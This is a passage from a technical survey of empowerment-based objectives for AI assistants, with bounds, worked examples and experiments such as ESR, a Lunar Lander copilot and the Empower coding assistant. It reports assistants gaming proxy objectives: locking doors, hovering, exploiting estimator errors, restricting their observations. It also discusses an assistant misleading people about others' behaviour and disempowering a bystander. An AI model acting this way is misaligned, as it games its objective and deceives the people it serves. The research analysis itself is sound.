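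Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. The person never gets the right drink, but an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, because coffee reliably indicates that the person wanted tea.

| Wiring | Potential empowerment | Goal revelation | Minimum implied by attainment | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
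| correct | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.9 |
| swapped | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of goals and any reassignment of outcomes among them. Mutual information depends on whether different goals lead to different outcomes, not on whether each goal leads to the intended outcome. So no formula that uses only goal revelation can guarantee that people reach their goals.

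The failure happens only if the person keeps pressing the same button. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other one and again get the right drink 90% of the time. The example therefore applies to people who have no time to learn, cannot see what their actions do, or face an interface too complicated to relearn.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had met the same problem when designing interfaces for people who control a computer or robot through signals such as eye movements. They point out that scrambling a keyboard's keys leaves the information between keypresses and typed characters unchanged. They therefore added a second term to the objective, the mutual information between the current state and the person's command. They assumed that people give noisier commands through confusing interfaces, so this term should favour intuitive ones. In 540,000 recorded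 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games, the rank correlation between the combined score and success at the task averaged 0.43.

This solution works only if the confusion makes the person's commands noisier. A person who confidently presses the wrong button for tea gives commands that are as regular as before, so the score would not change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure attainment directly. Attainment falls to zero after the swap whether or not the person becomes noisier, but it has to be calculated from a model of how the person pursues each goal. A model in which people always choose the best action will predict that they adapt to the swap immediately, so the measure would miss the problem.

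### Different goals, same behaviour

Goal revelation can also be low when a person always reaches their goal. Suppose a person has one of a hundred goals, and that going to the kitchen satisfies fifty of them and going to the garden satisfies the other fifty. The person always reaches their goal, but an observer learns only which group of fifty it belongs to, which is 1 bit out of 6.64.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the observer's remaining uncertainty into two parts. One part comes from different goals that lead to the same behaviour, and the other from different behaviours that lead to the same events. In the kitchen example, all 5.64 remaining bits come from goals that share a behaviour. Goal revelation cannot exceed the entropy of the person's behaviour, so it is at most 1 bit when a hundred goals produce only two behaviours.

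An assistant that maximizes goal revelation therefore has a reason to make the person's goals harder to reach. Suppose it could replace the kitchen and garden with a hundred booths, each of which serves a single goal, works 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Goal revelation would rise from 1 bit to 0.6 × 6.64 = 3.99 bits, while the person's success rate would fall from 100% to 60%.

### How often the measures agree in random environments

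Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared these measures in 50,000 random states, none of which contain useless switches or swapped wires. The human always picks the best action, so no influence is wasted on noise, and the two middle quantities in the chain are equal.

On average, potential empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the minimum implied by attainment was 0.274 bits. An observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about which of the five outcomes is the goal. Of these, 1.69 bits remained because the actions had unpredictable results, and only 0.14 bits because different goals led to the same action. In about a third of the states, at least two goals had the same best action.

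| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| potential empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| goal revelation and minimum from attainment | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| potential empowerment and minimum from attainment | 0.58 | not reported |

When two measures disagreed about the best state, they usually did not disagree by much. The state with the best attainment was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for potential empowerment. But an assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the state with the most empowerment, and these percentiles do not measure how high attainment is there.

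These environments also meet the conditions for J ≥ 2^C/N, so high empowerment guarantees some reward in every state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that adding either useless influence or swapped outcomes could reduce the agreement between empowerment and reward to zero. The correlation of 0.58 is therefore a poor guide to environments where people can influence many things they don't care about.

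### When information about the goal does guarantee success

Research on training artificial agents had already found that reaching goals sets a lower bound on mutual information. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of training an agent without a specific task. One rewards the agent for getting close to whatever goal it receives, and the other rewards it for developing skills that an observer can tell apart, which raises the mutual information between skill and state.

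Let q(z | s) be any rule by which an observer who sees state s assigns probabilities to the possible goals z. However poor the rule is,

I(Z; S) ≥ E[ log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z) ]

Choi and colleagues use a fixed rule in which the observer assumes that the goal is normally distributed around the agent's current position. The right-hand side then equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between the agent and its goal, so training an agent to approach its goals raises a lower bound on information. They describe this bound as very loose, since the observer's rule never improves.

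Most skill-learning methods improve the rule during training, which tightens the bound but removes the agent's reason to approach the goal, because the agent can use any code the observer can learn. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved a point around a plane while the observer learned a linear rule. The rule recovered the two directions of movement, but only up to rotation and reflection, so a command for "up" might have sent the point left. This does no harm if the agent invents its own skills and can name them as it likes. But if a person gives the command and means "up", the point may move the wrong way, just as the drinks machine with swapped wires serves the wrong drink.

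Modirshanechi and colleagues showed that this cannot happen if the agent is consistent, meaning that it reaches each goal at least as often when pursuing that goal as when pursuing any other. In their setting, every state is equally likely to be the goal. In one version, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it is at the goal after exactly K steps, so J is again a probability of success. Their lower bound on the information between the goal and the final state is the same formula that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive from Fano's inequality, but they also prove an upper bound for consistent agents.

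A slightly weaker version of their upper bound follows from the argument for a single choice, with goals in place of actions. If I is the information between the goal and the final state, then I ≤ log₂(NJ) for a consistent agent, and therefore

J ≥ 2^I / N

This guarantee runs in the direction an assistant needs, from influence to success. With four possible goals and 1 bit of information about the goal in the final state, the agent succeeds at least half the time. The two main assumptions exclude both failures described above. The person must be consistent, which excludes the machine with swapped wires, and every state must be equally likely to be the goal, which excludes the switches.

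The information must also concern the state that earns the reward. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe an agent whose skills take different paths but end in the same state. The path fully identifies the skill, but the agent reaches only one of its possible goals, whichever skill it uses. They also prove that, in deterministic environments, the equality J = 2^C/N extends from one choice to K steps if only the final state counts and the agent chooses the best sequence of actions for each goal.

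With noise or mistakes, the guarantee depends on how much information the final state gives about the goal, which can be much less than empowerment. A person who acts at random is consistent, because they reach any given goal equally often whichever goal they are supposed to be pursuing. They may have a lot of influence, but the final state gives no information about their goal, so the guaranteed success rate is 1/N.

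## How rational the human and how long the horizon must be

An assistant can compute a person's empowerment without assuming anything about how well the person chooses, because mutual information is defined for any behaviour, whether or not it serves a goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this as an advantage. But a guarantee about reward needs some assumption about how the person's goals affect their actions. Information is in bits throughout this section.

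### Errors in the world and errors in choosing

Suppose a person wants to enter one of eight rooms, and each room is equally likely to be the one they want. An assistant can give them either four doors or eight, and each door leads reliably to its own room. With four doors, the person picks the right one 90% of the time if it is there. With eight, the choice is harder and they pick the right one only 40% of the time. Suppose also that, with their mistakes and guesses included, they use all the available doors equally often.

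With four doors, only half of the possible goals are reachable, so J = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with J = 0.40 with eight doors. Potential and effective empowerment are both 2 bits with four doors and 3 bits with eight, so an assistant that maximizes either one opens all eight doors and leaves the person worse off.

Now suppose the person always picks the right door, but the doors themselves fail at the same rates and lead to one of the other available rooms at random:

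| Source of errors | Doors | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | four, 90% correct | 2 bits | 0.69 bits | 0.45 |
| person | eight, 40% correct | 3 bits | 0.34 bits | 0.40 |
| doors | four, 90% correct | 1.37 bits | 0.69 bits | 0.45 |
| doors | eight, 40% correct | 0.34 bits | 0.34 bits | 0.40 |

Only errors in the world reduce empowerment, not the person's own errors. When the person picks the wrong door, their choice still determines which room they enter, so it counts as influence. Goal revelation is the same for both kinds of error because it depends only on how likely each outcome is under each goal.

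### Guarantees for people who make mistakes

The single-choice bound J ≥ 2^C/N, where C is potential empowerment, fails in the first two rows. It would guarantee rewards of 0.5 and 1. We can repair it if we know how often the person chooses well. If they pick the best action for every reachable goal with probability at least q, then

J ≥ q × 2^C / N

This gives exactly 0.45 and 0.40 in the example. For a Boltzmann-rational human choosing among k actions, the average loss from imperfect choice is at most (ln k)/β, so

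J ≥ 2^C / N − (ln k)/β

This bound is often loose. For a person who picks the correct door out of four 90% of the time, β is 3.3 and the bound guarantees only 0.08. But this bound improves as β grows, whereas the 2024 bound weakens.

The chance of making a mistake also grows with the number of steps. Suppose a person reaches one of 1,024 rooms by turning left or right ten times, and makes each turn correctly 90% of the time. Their potential empowerment is 10 bits, but they reach the room they want only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. They would do better if they could turn back after a mistake. Guarantees over many steps therefore require either a very low chance of a mistake at each step or a way to correct mistakes.

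### Building mistakes into the measure

Heitzig and Potham give the assistant a goal-conditioned model of human behaviour, which specifies how likely a person with a given goal is to take each action in each state. The assistant doesn't need to know the person's actual goal. For each possible goal, it uses the model to predict how often the person would succeed, and then combines these predictions into a measure of the person's individual power.

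The model can include several kinds of limited rationality. In one version, the person acts out of habit with some probability and otherwise makes a Boltzmann-rational choice. The person also has beliefs about what others will do, and these may be wrong. β can vary from state to state. An assistant that uses this model has a reason to prefer situations in which people choose more carefully.

In the example with eight rooms, individual power without discounting and with ζ = 1 is 1.85 bits for four doors and 1.68 bits for eight. These values rank the two options correctly, but both are below potential empowerment, so Heitzig and Potham's inequality fails. The inequality holds only if a person uses their actions well, because it compares what the person achieves with what the best use of those actions could transmit. Heitzig and Potham add that behaviour that attains channel capacity is usually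 quite random, unlike the behaviour of someone pursuing a goal.

They also argue that their assistant would avoid overwhelming people with options. If a Boltzmann-rational human chooses among k options that each satisfy a different goal, individual power is highest at

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 3.3 and the recommended ζ = 2, the formula gives 26 options. This limit comes from the preference for reliability, since the formula has no finite maximum as ζ approaches 1. If there are 100 equally likely goals, offering 26 options gives a reward of 0.135, while offering all 100 gives 0.21, because the person's goal is then always on the list, even though they pick correctly less often.

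With a fixed β, more options never reduce average reward in this set-up. Someone who picks correctly among four doors 90% of the time should manage 79% among eight. Accuracy would drop to 40% only if β fell from 3.3 to 1.5, meaning that the person chose more carelessly when there were more doors. In that case, an assistant that had observed the person only with four doors and assumed a constant β would open all eight, expecting a reward of 0.79 when the actual reward would be 0.40. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour makes people look more capable than they are.

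An assistant with a good model of the person can work out when to check an instruction. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders one of two actions and makes a mistake 10% of the time, when ordering and when confirming. The assistant acts if the order and all the confirmations agree, and otherwise starts again. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two. One confirmation is best, because the delay from a second outweighs the errors it prevents. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant maximizing channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

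These benefits depend on other assumptions. The assistant needs a set of possible goals, a description of people's habits and their beliefs about one another, and an estimate of how carefully they choose. It doesn't have to guess which goal a person has, but it must know how the person would behave under each one.

### When the person misjudges the assistant

People also fail because they don't know what the assistant will do. Suppose an assistant fetches a hammer if a person raises one hand and a saw if they raise the other, but the person doesn't know which hand means which. The person wants each tool equally often and has to guess, so they get the right one half the time. Explaining the code raises their success rate to 100%. Potential and effective empowerment are each 1 bit before and after the explanation, so an assistant that maximizes either gains nothing by explaining.

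The 2024 theorem excludes this problem because it assumes the human is Boltzmann-rational with respect to the assistant's actual policy. Heitzig and Potham assume instead that people cannot observe the policy and adapt to the assistant's past behavior. After one request, the person with the hammer and the saw knows the code. Over ten requests, they get the right tool 9.5 times on average if the assistant keeps the same code. If it is still learning and changes the code before each request, the person has to guess every time. The person still has 1 bit of influence over each request if we count the assistant's memory as part of the state.

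Heitzig and Potham prove that, under their objective, an assistant that helps one perfectly rational person and can make binding commitments should commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. The proof assumes that the person considers every action possible until the assistant rules it out, and that the person's goals do not depend on whether the assistant commits. The commitment changes only what the person expects, so they can plan better. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes an even more cautious model, in which the person expects the worst action that the assistant's commitments allow. For example, someone who requests a tool by raising a hand, but expects the wrong tool whichever hand they raise, has no reason to prefer either hand. The assistant therefore has a strong incentive to explain which hand requests which tool.

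Modelling beliefs also creates a risk. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped those people reach their goals. They suggest penalizing differences between people's beliefs about others and the predictions of the assistant's own model.

### Three horizons that often share one symbol

In this literature, the discount factor γ can determine how far after an action we look for its effects, how much the assistant values the person's future empowerment, or how much the person's reward shrinks with delay. The 2024 theorem uses one γ for all three and requires it to be close to 1. Heitzig and Potham use one discount factor for delays in reaching goals and another for the person's future power.

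Myers and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their experiments, although their theorem concerns much longer horizons. They also tested a greedy assistant that gave no weight to empowerment at later steps, and it did much worse.

Ellis and colleagues, however, define effective empowerment for their coding assistant with γ = 0. They consider only the next token, or fragment of text, that the person types, and measure how much information it carries about future text. They note that this information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the token. In their formal set-up, the program's text only grows, so every later version contains the token, and the information equals the uncertainty. It therefore doesn't matter how far ahead we look for the token's effect. Setting γ to 0 removes only the empowerment of later tokens from the sum.

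This makes the objective easy to estimate, but it does not measure how important a choice is. An arbitrary variable name counts as much as a decision about how the program should work if both are equally hard to predict. A typing error also counts, as choosing the wrong door did.

### Why the most empowered place depends on the horizon

Potential empowerment can keep growing as the horizon gets longer, because more states come within reach. On an open grid where a person can move in four directions or stand still, they can reach 5 squares in one step, 221 in ten and 20,201 in a hundred. Potential empowerment rises from 2.3 bits to 7.8 and then 14.3. But if the person has eight possible goals, specifying one takes only 3 bits at any horizon. Once all eight are within reach, further growth in empowerment adds nothing to the person's chance of success.

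A longer horizon can also change which place has the most empowerment. Ji and colleagues computed potential empowerment on two eight-by-eight grids, each divided by a wall with a narrow opening, which was in the centre of the first grid and in a corner of the second. At γ = 0.5, an average horizon of one step, empowerment was highest at the opening in the first grid and in the middles of the two sides in the second. At γ = 0.95, an average horizon of 19 steps, it was highest at the opening in both grids.

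Ji and colleagues explain this in terms of time saved. Suppose an agent makes repeated attempts to reach a chosen target state. In each attempt, it starts from the same state and follows a skill until a random stopping time, and it keeps trying until an attempt ends in the target. Using the right skill instead of a random one each time reduces the expected number of attempts by some factor, and empowerment is the average logarithm of that factor. For example, if four skills each lead reliably to a different room, a random skill takes four attempts on average and the right skill takes one, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At an opening between two regions, choosing the right direction saves a lot of time.

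A smaller example connects the change to reward. Two rooms, each three squares by three, have a single doorway square between them. An assistant decides where a person starts, and the person is equally likely to want any of the 19 squares. They have a fixed number of steps to get there:

| Steps allowed | Squares within reach from a room's centre | Squares within reach from the doorway |
|---|---|---|
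| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 19 |

If the person has one step, the centre of a room gives them a reward of 5/19, or 0.26, and the doorway gives 0.16. If they have four steps, the centre gives 0.74 and the doorway gives 1. An assistant that maximizes potential empowerment chooses correctly in both cases if its horizon matches the person's deadline. If it looks four steps ahead when the person has only one, it wrongly chooses the doorway, and if it looks one step ahead when the person has four, it wrongly chooses the centre.

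Another problem with very long fixed horizons is that potential empowerment stops depending on where the person starts, even when their reward still does. After eight steps, the person can reach every square from any starting point, so potential empowerment is 4.25 bits everywhere. But if the person gets a single reward of 1 on arrival and discounts delay with γ = 0.9, their average discounted reward is 0.77 from the doorway and 0.66 from a far corner.

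### The horizon each guarantee needs

The results that hold do not share a requirement for a short or a long horizon:

| Result | Horizon it needs |
|---|---|
| J ≥ 2^C/N for a single choice | the moment at which the person's reward counts |
| Ji and colleagues' adaptation bound | any γ between 0 and 1, if information and reward use the same one |
| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' limit on reward | any number of steps, if influence and success cover the same period |

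A longer horizon can make the limit on reward less useful. Once potential empowerment reaches log₂ N, the limit is 1 and rules nothing out, even if most of the person's influence is over things they don't care about. Of these results, only the 2024 theorem, which is false, specifically requires a long horizon.

The toggle board gives some reason to prefer short horizons, because empowerment over irrelevant switches kept growing with time. But even a one-step horizon would not have helped there. The assistant would still lock the doors, because the switches allow eight outcomes in one step and the doors allow only five.

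## What experiments show about empowerment and reward

If a person makes mistakes, none of the valid theorems guarantees that an assistant that raises their empowerment over many steps will also raise their reward. Researchers have instead trained assistants to raise empowerment and measured the person's resulting reward. Most of these tests used a computer program in place of the person. Information is in bits in this section unless stated otherwise.

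### Counting outcomes and measuring spread

Du and colleagues added empowerment to whatever else an assistant should care about, such as avoiding collisions:

assistant's reward = general reward + c × person's empowerment

The weight c sets how much empowerment counts. Computing channel capacity exactly would have been too slow for an assistant that learns while a person waits, so the experiments used approximations. On a small grid, empowerment was estimated by sampling 1,000 trajectories from a state, counting the distinct final arrangements of blocks and person, and taking the logarithm. Counting doesn't work if positions are continuous, because almost every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. In that case, the proxy was the variance of the final states after simulating random actions from the current state.

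A situation with higher variance can have lower empowerment. On a line of squares numbered 0 to 4, a person who can reach all five has 2.32 bits of potential empowerment, and the variance of those positions is 2. A person who can reach only the two ends has 1 bit, but the variance is 4. Random disturbances also add to the variance, even though nobody controls them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the variance proxy assumes noise is low and similar everywhere.

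They first tested both measures on the grid with heavy blocks. A simulated person moved straight towards a randomly chosen goal, starting either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side. For comparison, a goal-inference assistant updated its beliefs about the goal after every step the person took. It considered every square, or only two candidate squares, which in some trials did not include the true goal. A trial failed if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

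| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| infers it from two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| infers it from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| infers it from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| maximizes the spread of final states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

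Empowerment was slower than goal inference, but more reliable unless the candidate list was short and correct. Human reward, J, depends on both speed and reliability. If we use γ = 0.9 and assume every success took the average number of steps, J for a person in the centre is about 0.60 with empowerment, 0.76 with goal inference from a short, correct list, and 0.39 with goal inference over all squares. In the corner, empowerment (0.58) is only slightly better than goal inference over all squares (0.57). The spread proxy almost always got the person to the goal, but it took so long in the corner that its J there was the lowest of all, at 0.39.

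Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed wrong and pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, the assistant learned nothing more, and neither of them moved again. The person's waiting there was a strong hint that the goal was under the block, so an assistant with a better model of the person might have got out of the deadlock. Du and colleagues instead suggest switching to empowerment at that point, since freeing the person would mean moving the block.

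### Twenty people and a lunar lander

The same researchers then had real people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot could change the player's commands. It saw the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. One version learned from a reward for landing at the right site. The other got the same reward plus a bonus for empowerment, measured as the spread of the lander's final positions in ten random simulations. The study therefore tested empowerment as a supplement to the person's true reward, not as a substitute for it.

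With simulated pilots, the bonus helped most when the pilot often pressed the wrong button. A pilot who did so 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. For a pilot who tended to repeat the previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3% against 38.4%).

Twenty participants each played 50 games with each copilot, in balanced order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). Each copilot had trained for only 500 games with a simulated pilot, so the bonus may have sped up learning without improving the copilot's eventual performance. The study doesn't report a score for participants flying alone.

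Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it higher for giving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. In their comments, participants described a steadier lander that responded less to their left and right thrusters. The bonus apparently helped by making the lander more stable, while somewhat reducing the direct control that empowerment is supposed to measure.

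Success depended on c, the weight given to empowerment. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept more future states reachable but meant the lander never landed.

### How ESR turns records into a reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced ESR as a way to estimate effective empowerment in larger environments without simulating the future. ESR works from records of what the person and the assistant did and what happened later. It trains neural networks to compute three representations, each a list of 100 numbers:

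- φ(s, a, b) represents a state s, the human's action a and the assistant's action b.
- φ′(s, b) represents the same situation without the human's action.
- ψ(g) represents a later state g.

For training, ESR draws a batch of recorded moments and pairs each with a state that followed it a random number of steps later. A contrastive loss then teaches the networks to match every moment with its own later state and not with one from elsewhere in the batch. The inner product of two representations scores a match, and training raises

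ln [ exp(φᵢ·ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φᵢ·ψⱼ) ]

for each moment i, along with a mirror-image term that matches later states to moments. The same procedure trains φ′ with ψ. After ideal training, the scores are

φ·ψ(g) = ln [P(g | s, a, b) / P(g)] − ln C₁

φ′·ψ(g) = ln [P(g | s, b) / P(g)] − ln C₂

where P(g) is how common g is in the records, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second score from the first removes P(g):

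(φ − φ′)·ψ(g) = ln [P(g | s, a, b) / P(g | s, b)] + ln(C₂/C₁)

The average of the first term on the right is the information, in nats, that the human's action carries about the future state. The difference on the left is the assistant's reward. ESR repeatedly collects experience, updates the three representations and uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant on the new reward.

Suppose a person is equally likely to take either of two open doors, the door they take determines which room they are in later, and a tenth of all recorded states are in the left room. If they take the left door, φ·ψ is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 and φ′·ψ is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, ignoring constants. The assistant's reward is the difference, 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. If the assistant had made both doors lead to the left room, both scores would be 2.30 and the reward would be zero.

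Myers and colleagues argue that the constants do not affect which policy is best, which is true if the constants are the same everywhere. Song and colleagues, who adapted the estimator for language models, point out that the leftover terms can depend on the state and action, and may not cancel when batches are finite or training is imperfect. An assistant could then earn reward by steering towards states where the estimate is too high. In the simple text games where Song and colleagues could compute effective empowerment directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, so the error there was modest.

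ESR also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions and to learn by trial and error while working with them. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant might exploit the objective if it can restrict its own observations.

### ESR with blocks and in the kitchen

The ESR experiments began with the same block-moving task. Myers and colleagues used grids with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. With two blocks, ESR and the 2020 method reached similar rewards, although ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did much better than the 2020 method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

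ESR changed both the empowerment objective and how it is estimated. The older method measures how widely a person acting at random could spread out, while ESR measures the influence of the person's actual actions. The grid results do not separate the two changes, so they can't show whether effective empowerment is a better objective or just had a better estimator.

Myers and colleagues isolated the effect of planning ahead by testing a greedy version of ESR, with γ = 0 in the assistant's reinforcement learning. It did far worse than the standard version. This makes sense in a crowded grid, where the assistant may have to move one block out of the way, without immediately helping the person, before it can move the block that traps them.

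The larger test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes. A program that imitates recorded human play controlled one cook, and the assistant controlled the other. The reward-inference baseline tried to recover the human's reward from behaviour and then maximize it. The average rewards were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
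| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in all three kitchens, between 21% and 40% above the random assistant. The results average 15 runs in the Cramped Room and 5 in the Coordination Ring. The paper doesn't report how many runs it used for Asymmetric Advantages.

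The comparison with reward inference is less informative. Reward inference scored 30 points below random behaviour in the Cramped Room and about the same as random behaviour in the other two kitchens. An assistant with even a rough idea of the human's reward should do better than that, so the comparison shows that ESR worked better than one unsuccessful implementation, not that empowerment is better than inferring rewards. The table also lacks an assistant that knows the true reward, which would have shown how much help was possible.

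The 2020 method did even worse in the Cramped Room, where its score was less than a tenth of the random assistant's. It was also designed to increase the person's ability to affect the world. An assistant that optimizes a poor proxy for empowerment can therefore leave someone much worse off than one with no objective.

The theorems that require varied goals don't explain why ESR succeeded in Overcooked, where the human always wants to serve food. If the human had acted deterministically, effective empowerment would have been zero whatever the assistant did. ESR had something to maximize because the simulated human, a model that imitates human play, acts partly at random. In one example from the Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. This made the human's choice of pot matter more,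 but finishing the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner.

Myers and colleagues also did not report whether empowerment and reward rank a range of assistant policies in the same order. They trained the assistant on empowerment and then measured reward, which shows that the policies ESR found were good in these environments, but not that every increase in empowerment during training raised the reward. They acknowledge that real people may behave differently from their simulated humans.

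### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then keep writing when they can only guess what the programmer wants. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision.

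The training data are finished programs, with no ratings or test results. The method cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how probable each longer piece of the actual continuation is. It keeps the longest piece whose probability p satisfies

−log₂ p < η

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, the whole piece must have a probability of at least about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the first three together have a probability of 0.92, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.55. The assistant would learn to suggest three tokens and then stop.

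To test the method, Ellis and colleagues had a large language model play the programmer on 554 competition problems. In each round it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens itself. They used two models as programmers, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and three smaller models as assistants. The rival assistants were the same small models, either without extra training or with training on continuations of fixed or random length. A problem counted as solved if the program passed every test:

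| Programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, but the standard errors are about two percentage points, so its lead in the fifth row could be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. In the full results, gains of about that size appear only with the small Llama assistant. Empower's gain there was 191% over training on 20-token continuations with the Llama programmer, and 184% over training on ten-token continuations with the Gemma programmer. With the two Qwen assistants, its gains over a trained baseline were at most 107%. Its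 gains over the best rival in each row ranged from 10% to 151%.

Ellis and colleagues also counted the programmer's effort. A correct program scored 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), and an incorrect one scored zero. A correct program that required reading 500 suggested tokens and writing 200 therefore scored 0.86. This measure resembles J because it rewards success and discounts that reward for the work required. Empower also led in all six pairings on this measure.

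But the results do not include the simulated programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was best but not whether any of them helped. This matters because, as Ellis and colleagues note, an assistant whose suggestions the programmer mostly rejects can seem better because the programmer solved the problem without it. With the Llama programmer and the small Llama assistant, the programmer accepted more suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens than from Empower (54% against 32%), but solved fewer problems with it (15.6% against 28.2%).

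### What eighteen programmers preferred

The human study measured acceptance and preference but reported no success rates. Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

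Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If they had chosen at random, a majority at least that large would occur about 1.5% of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily happen by chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant. It interrupted them less often, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

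Participants later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion from Empower and 12.9 from the other assistant. Ellis and colleagues count this as evidence that people used more of what they accepted from Empower. But the difference may just reflect Empower's shorter suggestions. If the accepted suggestions were about as long as the average suggestion, participants deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant.

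The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. After a pilot study of what people liked, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16, so the assistant could suggest text that was far from certain. The rival assistant had no extra training, so any difference between the two could come from stopping at decisions, from training on programs, or from making shorter suggestions.

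Preference may be a poor substitute for reward. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude for signs that the assistant might be weakening people's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. This is disempowerment in a different sense from the information-theoretic one. Users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential for this kind of disempowerment. The paper warns that optimizing for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's longer-term empowerment.

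### What an upper bound on empowerment establishes

Ellis and colleagues justify their method by noting that a person's next token cannot carry more information about the future text than there is uncertainty about the token itself. If we can predict what the person will type, typing it has little influence, so the assistant may as well type it for them. This inequality gives an upper bound on empowerment and does not involve reward, whereas a guarantee about reward would be a lower bound on J.

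Empower estimates the uncertainty as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the language model gave to the token the person actually wrote. Averaged over everything the person might write, this estimate is at least as large as the true entropy, even if the model predicts badly, so the upper bound still holds on average. But a single estimate can be too low. If a person types "<" 90% of the time and "<=" otherwise, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but a model that predicts these probabilities correctly gives an estimate of only 0.15 bits when the person types "<".

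That example also shows that a choice can have low influence but high stakes. An assistant that always fills in "<" takes over a choice that carries less than half a bit of information. But whenever the person wanted "<=", accepting the suggestion may make the whole program fail. Whether handing over predictable text helps therefore depends on how much harm the rare mistakes do and how often the person catches them, and the bound includes neither factor.

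### When a second person is present

An assistant can also increase one person's influence by reducing someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with movable boxes. The user and the bystander each received a reward for reaching their own goal, and then a new goal appeared. The assistant learned either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal, and neither objective included the bystander.

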